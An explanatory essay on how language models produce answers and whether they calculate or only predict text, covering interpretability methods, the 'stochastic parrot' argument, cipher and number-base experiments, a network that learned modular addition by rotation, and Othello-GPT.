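# Language models as next-token predictors, and whether they calculate or only appear to

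## How a language model produces an answer, and what would count as calculating

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program gives high probability to whatever came next in an enormous collection of documents. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for sums, dates and explanations, and the replies usually read as though someone had worked them out or looked them up. Researchers can partly check whether the model does either by examining its internal procedure. This requires some knowledge of how the model works and a definition of calculating precise enough that a model could fail to meet it.

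### From text to the next token

A model handles text in tokens, which are units such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. Models split text differently, and this matters for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable numbers, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues explain in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). The prompt "226 - 68 =" is therefore four tokens long, and the model can produce the answer, 158, as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits has to produce the 1, the 5 and the 8 in turn.

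Most leading models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B). In each layer, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons add to the list at each position in the text. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a score for each position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP neuron processes one position at a time. Roughly, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, fires if the sum is high enough, and adds a fixed list scaled by how strongly it fired. If $a_n$ is the strength with which neuron $n$ fires and $v_n$ is its fixed list, the neurons in a layer together add $\sum_n a_n v_n$.

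Nikankin and colleagues found that, for the prompt "226 - 68 =", a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, the equals sign. Neurons in the later half of the model's layers then raise the score of the correct answer, 158.

That score is a logit. At the end of a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers, the model gives one logit to each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

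$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "2 + 2 =", with logits of 3.0 for "4", 1.0 for "5" and 0.8 for "3". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. Ordinary software outside the network then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. So the model can give the right answer the highest score and still output a wrong one about one time in five. Operators can make such errors rarer by dividing all the logits by a "temperature" below one before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "4" rises to 0.97. Software that always picks the top token removes the randomness. In each case, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

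### The training loss

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts. The standard one, the loss, adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here is the loss for the text "2 + 2 = 4", with invented probabilities for a half-trained model and natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −log p |
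| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start of text) | 2 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 2 | + | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 2 + | 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 2 + 2 | = | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 + 2 = | 4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total is 9.21. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, which is the probability the model gives the whole text. The negative logarithm of 0.0001 is also 9.21, so the loss is another way of writing that probability. For each of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), the training algorithm computes whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

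Most of the 9.21 loss comes from predictions that don't involve arithmetic, such as that a document will open with a "2". Only the last row depends on adding, and raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.99 would lower the loss by only 0.21. The loss also measures agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. In the passages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* where two and two make five, a model that expects "five" has a lower loss than one that expects "four". Because the loss depends only on the probabilities, it does not determine which procedure the model learns for producing them, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues.

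### Model, assistant and product

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with a second question, as an exam paper would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, post-training, in which developers train the base model further on chosen examples and then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the answer to a maths problem. "Trained to predict the next token" therefore describes all of the base model's training but only part of the assistant's, which also rewarded right answers.

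A model such as GPT-5 is different from a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other software. If such a product multiplies two long numbers correctly, a calculator program may have produced the result, in which case it is not evidence of what the network can do in a forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying pretrained models with no tools, no extra training on arithmetic and no worked examples in the prompt.

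### Why the procedure is hidden, and how researchers look for it

Nobody wrote the procedure Llama3-8B uses to subtract 68 from 226. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but they are eight billion unlabeled numbers. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare language models to organisms, whose mechanisms also arise without anyone programming them.

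A model's method can be very unlike a person's. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2) with a Fourier transform, which uses waves of different frequencies. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) say there are few studies of the algorithms that language models learn.

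Four methods supply most of the evidence.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from the model's internal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick out the answer to a sum from among 1,000 candidates, at every layer and position of Llama3-8B. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 upwards. A probe can show that information is present at a given place but not that the model uses it, because the probe can rely on a pattern that has no effect on the model's output.

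In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and replaces a single component's output with that component's output on another prompt. With "226 - 68 =" as the main prompt and "21 + 17 =" as the donor, a component matters if the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. Patching can show that a component causes part of the difference between the model's answers to two prompts, but it cannot detect the effect of anything the prompts share. For example, a swap between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" cannot reveal what makes the model answer with a city.

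Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) measures this gap. If the outputs of two components affect the answer through a cubic formula, the formula has ten coefficients, but in the simplest idealised case single patches supply only seven independent constraints on them. With five components, they supply 16 constraints for 56 coefficients. How much this matters in practice is less clear. When Kadu and colleagues patched two linked heads of GPT-2 small together, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62 per cent, a result they class as exploratory.

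Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Nikankin and colleagues identified a set of components as the arithmetic circuit and replaced the output of every other component with its average. The model kept 96 per cent of its full performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Ablation can show that a part is needed, or that a set of parts is enough, but not what a part does. A small effect may only mean that other parts compensate for the missing one.

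Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of the four. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a second network to stand in for the MLP neurons. Its units, called features, are active on few inputs and correspond to something a person can name more often than neurons do. In the graph for a prompt, the nodes are the active features and the edges are their effects on one another. The model correctly completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed features for their initials, which fed features that promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the model itself, the features promoting a word that begins with "DA" also weakened.

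An attribution graph can propose a whole chain of steps for one prompt, but it describes the stand-in network, so each step is a hypothesis until an intervention on the real model confirms it. On a varied set of test prompts, the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model matched that model's top choice about half the time. For an individual graph, the method adds correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, without explaining it. When a larger model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answered B, but the graph did not show how the model selected 1945.

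With all four methods, a plausible explanation can still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues write that their field has commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they list interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false. Agreement between two methods that fail in different ways is therefore much stronger evidence than a clear result from one.

### Lookup, heuristic and algorithm

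Lookup means returning a stored answer for a stored input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a school multiplication table, which lists the products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 but has no entry for 13 × 12.

A heuristic is a rule that narrows down the answer for some inputs without guaranteeing it. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, combining this neuron with a second rule that fixed the last digit at 8 would still leave 158, 168 and 178 as possible answers.

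An algorithm is a sequence of operations that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. In column addition, for example, you add 47 and 25 by adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing the 2 and carrying the 1, then adding 4, 2 and the carried 1 to get 7. The answer is 72, and the same steps work for numbers of any length.

The boundaries between lookup, heuristics and algorithms are less clear than the definitions suggest. Some critics have suggested that language models work like a "fuzzy" table, which groups similar inputs and returns the answer for the group. In Yetman's example, a translator that has stored "kitten" but not "kitty" compares the letter pairs in the two words and returns *chaton* for both. Yetman replies that sorting new inputs by their features is already more than lookup. Under the definitions above, the sorting rule is a heuristic. A set of heuristics that together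 picked out the right answer for every input would be an algorithm, however odd it looked. Running an algorithm is calculating by any account, unlike returning a stored answer. A collection of heuristics that gives the right answer for most inputs is harder to classify, and it is more useful to ask how it behaves than whether it calculates.

The three procedures lead to different results under three tests.

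| Procedure | Inputs absent from training | Inputs longer than any in training | Altering an intermediate value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | No answer, or a wrong one | No answer, or a wrong one | No intermediate value exists |
| Heuristics | Often right | Accuracy falls away | The answer may shift, or other rules may hold it in place |
| Algorithm | Right | Right, as long as there is room for the working | The answer becomes the one that the altered value implies |

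Testing a language model on unseen inputs can show that it does more than look up stored answers, but cannot show whether it uses heuristics or an algorithm. In an Othello experiment that Yetman recounts, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game, and left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data. On games that included the missing quarter, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, against 99.99 per cent for a model trained without the gap. A model that had only stored its training games could not have done that. But later work, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the Othello model relies on many separate heuristics.

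Outsiders seldom know what a large model's training text contained, so experimenters have to construct inputs that it is unlikely to contain. In another study that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty colour codes with their names, then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing new but preserved the relations between colours, and 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings at random.

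Longer inputs are a better test of whether a model uses an algorithm or heuristics, because a rule that fits results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the billions. Success on long inputs is strong evidence that the model uses an algorithm. Failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails on ten-digit numbers, even though it uses an algorithm.

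The most direct test is to alter an intermediate value, which requires access to the model's internals. If a model adds 47 and 25 by columns, it holds a carried 1 somewhere, and changing that 1 to 0 should lower the answer from 72 to 62. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar result for a geography question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had used a stored link directly from the question to "Austin", there would have been no intermediate step to alter. Failing to find an intermediate value doesn't show that the model has none, because the experimenter may have looked in the wrong place.

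### How large a table would have to be

One of the three procedures is to look up the sum in a table. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so a table for adding any two of them needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries (counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately). The table quickly becomes enormous as the numbers get longer.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training models on random data, which has no pattern to exploit. It found that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the answers alone would take the following.

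| Digits in each number | Ordered pairs | Bits per answer | Parameters needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,100 | 7.5 | about 17,000 |
| 4 | 81 million | 14.1 | about 320 million |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 34.1 | about 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

Any current model could easily store a full table of two-digit sums, so perfect accuracy on such sums is not evidence of calculation. A table of four-digit sums would take up about 4 per cent of the capacity of a model the size of Llama3-8B, so the model has room for one, but its training data probably contains too few examples. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier measurements, which found that a model stores 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appears 100 times. Including each of the 81 million four-digit sums 100 times would take 8.1 billion worked sums.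 A developer could generate that many, but ordinary web text is very unlikely to contain them.

Storing a table of ten-digit sums would take about 770 million models with a trillion parameters each. Treating 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as one entry only halves that number. Because the table is highly regular, a model could compress it into far less space than random data would need, but something would then have to regenerate the entries from the compressed form. A short rule that regenerates every entry of an addition table is an algorithm for addition.

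Even very small transformers can add long numbers accurately. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits, writing the answer one digit at a time. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and got all 10,000 held-out random sums right. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about six of those answers. Even fewer parameters are enough when the weights are set by design instead of training. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a five-parameter transformer, which got all 10,010 test additions right. These networks only add, and entrants may arrange the digits to suit the task, for instance by reversing them. A general model has to learn addition from the sums in its training text, in whatever form people wrote them.

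## The argument that a text predictor does not calculate

A common argument holds that a language model cannot be calculating, because of the way developers train it. It runs as follows.

1. Developers train the model only to predict text.
2. Training of this kind rewards probable continuations, not correct ones.
3. So when an answer looks calculated, it comes from patterns the model learned in text.
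4. So the model does not calculate.

The argument is so familiar that language models produce it themselves. In *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosophy teacher describes an exam question on why models write eloquent essays but make mistakes in basic arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that models "generate an answer that seems statistically likely" instead of performing calculations. The teacher thought this would pass as an exam answer but was much too generic to settle how far language models can go in mathematics.

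The first premise is true of base models. Chat assistants have also had post-training, so for them the argument must also assume that prediction shapes the model more than post-training does, because it takes up more of the training. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption as a conjecture.

### Meaning, belief and multiplication

The best-known statements of the argument are about different things, and only some of them concern calculation.

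*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to get across, and argues that a system cannot learn this relation from the language alone. In the paper's thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps it. The octopus is very good at statistics, and in time it can pass for one of the two in small talk. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give a useful reply because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

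In an appendix, Bender and Koller extended the point to sums. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals", which it failed to continue correctly. They argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. GPT-3 came out the same year as their paper. Its largest version got 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions right without worked examples, as Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*.

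Extending the argument to sums was a mistake because arithmetic doesn't need meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Column addition is a procedure on digits, and a pocket calculator carries it out without intending anything, so a system could fail the octopus test completely and still calculate.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using information about how those forms combine but without reference to meaning (quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, 2024). "Haphazardly stitching together" describes a mechanism, and nobody can infer a model's mechanism from its training objective. *Existential Conversations* says that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots.

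The most careful version of the argument, in Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), is that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because, fundamentally, all it does is predict sequences. Suppose someone asks a model to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Shanahan argues that the person is really asking which words are most likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle".

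Many readers took this to mean that a model is *just* a next-token predictor. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that he was asking when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief". He had written that many tasks that need intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, but he now thinks "cast as" would have been better.

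That correction matters for sums. We can treat "47 + 25 =" as a question about which token is likely to come next, and the answer is still 72. How the model finds that token remains open. Shanahan allows that training may produce internal mechanisms of some kind, and denies only that they could be sensitive to truth, since a bare model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. A pocket calculator has nothing to check its answers against either, but we still say it calculates.

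The psychologist Gary Marcus argues from models' errors in calculation instead of from their training objective. In *Math is hard* (2023), he discusses MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million worked arithmetic problems. It got 85.16 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with ChatGPT's 5.43 per cent, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. A calculator would score 100 per cent throughout. Marcus infers that the model generalises by similarity, so it does best on problems similar to its training examples, and that language models never learn an algorithm for multiplication.

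This is a reasonable inference for MathGLM, since heuristics would produce falling accuracy on longer inputs, but the "never" goes well beyond one model. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* mentions a counterexample: the computer scientist Yuntian Deng trained GPT-2, a much weaker model, to do intermediate steps internally, and it learned to multiply long numbers almost perfectly. The same post points out that critics used to make a parallel argument about language, that neural networks cannot master grammar because grammar consists of rules and neural networks cannot learn rules. Current models write grammatically, so at least one of those premises was false.

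### Probable answers and correct ones

The premise that training rewards probable answers over correct ones is only partly right. Most documents that contain "47 + 25 =" continue with 72, so the best prediction is also the correct answer. The probable answer and the correct one differ when the text is often wrong, as with popular misconceptions, and can also differ when the text is right but the model is unsure.

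McCoy and colleagues worked out what should happen in the case of an unsure model. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question. The second measures how common the answer is as text, whatever the question. If exactly one answer fits, the first factor is zero for all the others, so how common they are makes no difference. But neural networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so a common wrong answer can still score higher than a rare right one.

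McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". One of their messages decodes to "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 decoded it as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." To use invented numbers, suppose the enciphered letters favoured "Annathon" over "Annabeth" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 100 times as common in text. Multiplying the two factors would favour the wrong name by 5 to 1.

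The full experiment used 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" A second, less probable set replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). Shuffling those words gave a third set that was less probable still ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). Decoding takes the same steps for all three sets. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent of the time if it was an improbable one.

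The software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the errors. GPT-4 also spelled 999 of 1,000 test words correctly, so a lack of access to the letters inside its tokens does not explain them either.

Bayes' rule also suggests that the probability of the answer should affect accuracy more than the probability of the question, and the results fit this. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the cipher, so that every answer was gibberish, its accuracy fell only from 21 per cent for probable sentences to 11 per cent for improbable ones.

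This is the best evidence for the premise, because the experimenters changed the answer's probability but kept the task the same. But it is poor evidence that GPT-4 wasn't decoding. Nobody could guess "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" from knowing common English, so a model that gets 13 per cent of such sentences exactly right must be mapping letters somehow. The results fit a decoder that makes mistakes and fills the gaps with likely words, much as a person does when reading bad handwriting.

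### Common numbers and common rules

Frequency can also affect a model during training, by determining how many examples it learns from. Razeghi and colleagues studied this in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. Its 800-gigabyte training set, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They showed the model two worked examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy when the first number was among the most frequent tenth with its accuracy when the first number was among the least frequent tenth.

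The difference was 77.6 percentage points for multiplication, where accuracy averaged 35.9 per cent, and 16.8 points for addition, where it averaged 88.2 per cent. Ranking problems by how often the first number and the *answer* occur within a few words of each other widened the multiplication gap to 89.9 points. Even the numbers counted as rare occur millions of times in the Pile.

Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with the training text, because the most common numbers below 100 include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by with any method. Comparing neighbouring numbers avoids some of this problem, and GPT-J was still more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. The gap nearly disappeared in one test, where GPT-J was given eight examples and converted decades to years almost perfectly, whether the number was common or not. The task only required adding a zero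 to the end of the number, which GPT-J seems to have learned as a rule.

McCoy and colleagues looked at the frequency of whole tasks, pairing common tasks with rare ones that a simple procedure would handle equally well.

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
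| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

Some calculations are common in text because people have a use for them. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Julius Caesar used a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3 per cent for every other shift. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 lies between two shifts that it handled well. In a control task, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

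These figures are from 2023, and the prompts simply asked for an answer. McCoy and colleagues chose such prompts because they were claiming that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly not claiming that models can't do the harder ones.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the same idea to addition by changing the number base. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the example 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. In the right column, 7 plus 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the left column, 2 plus 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so you write another 0 and carry 1. Someone who adds by columns has to change only the number at which a column carries.

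Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit additions in each of five bases. These are the percentages it got right.

| How GPT-4 answered | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

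Misunderstood instructions explain little of GPT-4's drop in accuracy outside base 10, because when asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Closeness to base 10 does not explain the drop either, because GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they occur much more often in text.

Poor transfer to base 9 shows that GPT-4's skill at addition is tied to base 10. The model could have stored its base-10 sums, which would easily fit, but it could also be using heuristics tuned to base 10 or an algorithm with the ten built in. An old mechanical adding machine with ten teeth on each wheel calculates, yet it also fails in base 9. The last row of the table also counts against pure recall, because sixteen examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 to 88.4 per cent without changing any of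 its weights. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

### The same tests on later models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with rewards to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought before answering. If the effects came from next-token prediction, this extra training might have removed them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier work to test this.

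The gap between common and rare tasks almost closed. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. The gap returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

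The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. o1 did much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap between the least and most probable sentences was at least as wide. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may enter as the model writes its chain of thought, or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. They couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hid the chain of thought.

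Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers at the end of 2024, with an open-ended prompt and no tools. On ordinary English, it got 82 per cent of the texts exactly right at a shift of 3, 40 per cent at a shift of 6 and 34 per cent at a shift of 9. On nonsense words, the figures were 16, 20 and 18 per cent, so a common shift gave no advantage when the answer was not English. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the enciphered forms of some English words. The Bayesian account offers another explanation, that the model was using the probability of English text to correct its mistakes. Exact matching also misses partial success. At a shift of 9, GPT-4o got about 73 per cent of the characters in the nonsense texts right.

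They also asked GPT-4o to write out a table of letter substitutions before its answer. The tables were essentially always correct, but GPT-4o didn't apply them reliably. With this prompt, it got only 10 per cent of the answers right on English text at a shift of 6 and 2 per cent at a shift of 9.

*Strategy-Induct* returned to the ciphers in May 2026, using a method that writes instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. The instructions helped most with the rare shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap round from Z to A. They also helped some of the weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting, so those models had been making mistakes without them. GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026.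 The tendency to give probable answers has lasted longest, and it persisted through a change in training method.

### A network that adds by rotation

A model could calculate even if training always favours probable answers. The patterns it learns from text could include the rule for addition, which is a very regular pattern. Test scores alone can't show whether a model has learned this rule, because any finite set of answers fits many rules. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* gives the example of a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111. The child may be listing the five solutions of an equation. Someone has to look inside a network to know which rule it follows.

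In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network read two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the next token, with the usual loss. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got almost all the others right as well.

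The method it had learned is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2.

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network records a point by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5.
2. Combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. The network never adds the angles directly. It multiplies the coordinates, using the school formulas $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$. Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. That is the point at 60°. The full turn has dropped out without any separate step, since 270° plus 150° is 420°, or 60° past a full circle.
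3. Give each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its own point and the combined one. The number 2 is at 60°, so it scores 1, the highest possible.
4. Do the same with a different number of degrees per hour, and add up the scores.

The last step is needed because neighbouring answers score almost as well as the right one. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours and one turn per cycle, the neighbours would score above 0.99. Adding a second speed, such as 150° per hour on the 12-hour clock, separates the right answer from its neighbours.

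| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The real network used five speeds. Its totals served as the logits, so softmax gave nearly all the probability to the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn numbers into internal values consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, and many of the MLP neurons computed products of those waves. The network failed when the researchers removed the five key frequencies from the output, but did slightly better when they removed everything else. The network's method is an algorithm by the definition used here, because the same few operations give the right answer for every pair.

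Early in training, the network got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, so it was working as a lookup table. After thousands more passes through the data, it had switched to rotation. The text, the task and the measure of prediction stayed the same throughout, so either procedure could produce a low loss on the training sums.

The switch also depended on a penalty on large weights, which the researchers had added. This penalty, called weight decay, is a routine part of training, and without it the network kept using its table in their experiments. The rotation method needs smaller weights than a table of several thousand unrelated entries, so the penalty favoured it. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes later work showing that similar networks can learn several different algorithms for the same sums.

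A defender of the argument can reply that this network saw only correct sums, whereas a language model sees mostly prose. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) comes closer to the real situation, with models trained from scratch on text that was 7 per cent arithmetic. With no other help, they reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen problems after a median of 205 million tokens, or 31 million when each digit was a separate token. They hadn't simply stored the answers, but they could have used either heuristics or an algorithm.

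In the same experiments, every training problem came after about 500 tokens of other text. When the researchers put a new problem at the start of the input, accuracy was low and erratic, even for models that solved such problems almost perfectly in the usual place. A model can evidently have a working procedure and fail to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. That makes the failures on rare shifts and number bases harder to interpret, since some may have been failures of this kind.

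### The board inside the Othello model

Researchers have also looked inside Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves. Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each disc so that it and another of the player's discs trap a line of the opponent's discs between them. The trapped discs then flip. The training text gave only the square of each move, such as "E3", and never described the board or the rules. Knowing where each player's discs are helps a great deal in predicting a legal move, and one move can flip discs all over the board.

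Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of every square from the model's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong on about 1.7 per cent of squares, against about 26 per cent for the same probes on an untrained network. To check whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the internal numbers so that one disc appeared to have the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when the researchers left the internal numbers alone. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the model's training.

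At first, only complicated probes could read the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a very simple probe worked if it labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black. Because the players take turns, the same rule then applies at every move. The earlier difficulty had come from the researchers' choice of labels.

For a while, Othello-GPT was the standard example of a model that had worked out a system behind its text. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Lin, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model tracks the board with a large number of separate rules rather than a compact procedure for flipping discs. Each rule covers a small part of the board, and many are in single neurons. One such rule might treat the discs on B4 and C4 as a player's if that player has just moved to A4. This is often right,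 but it is wrong when the player has no disc at the far end of the line, because then nothing flips. With enough overlapping rules, most such errors cancel out, and the model chooses a legal move nearly every time.

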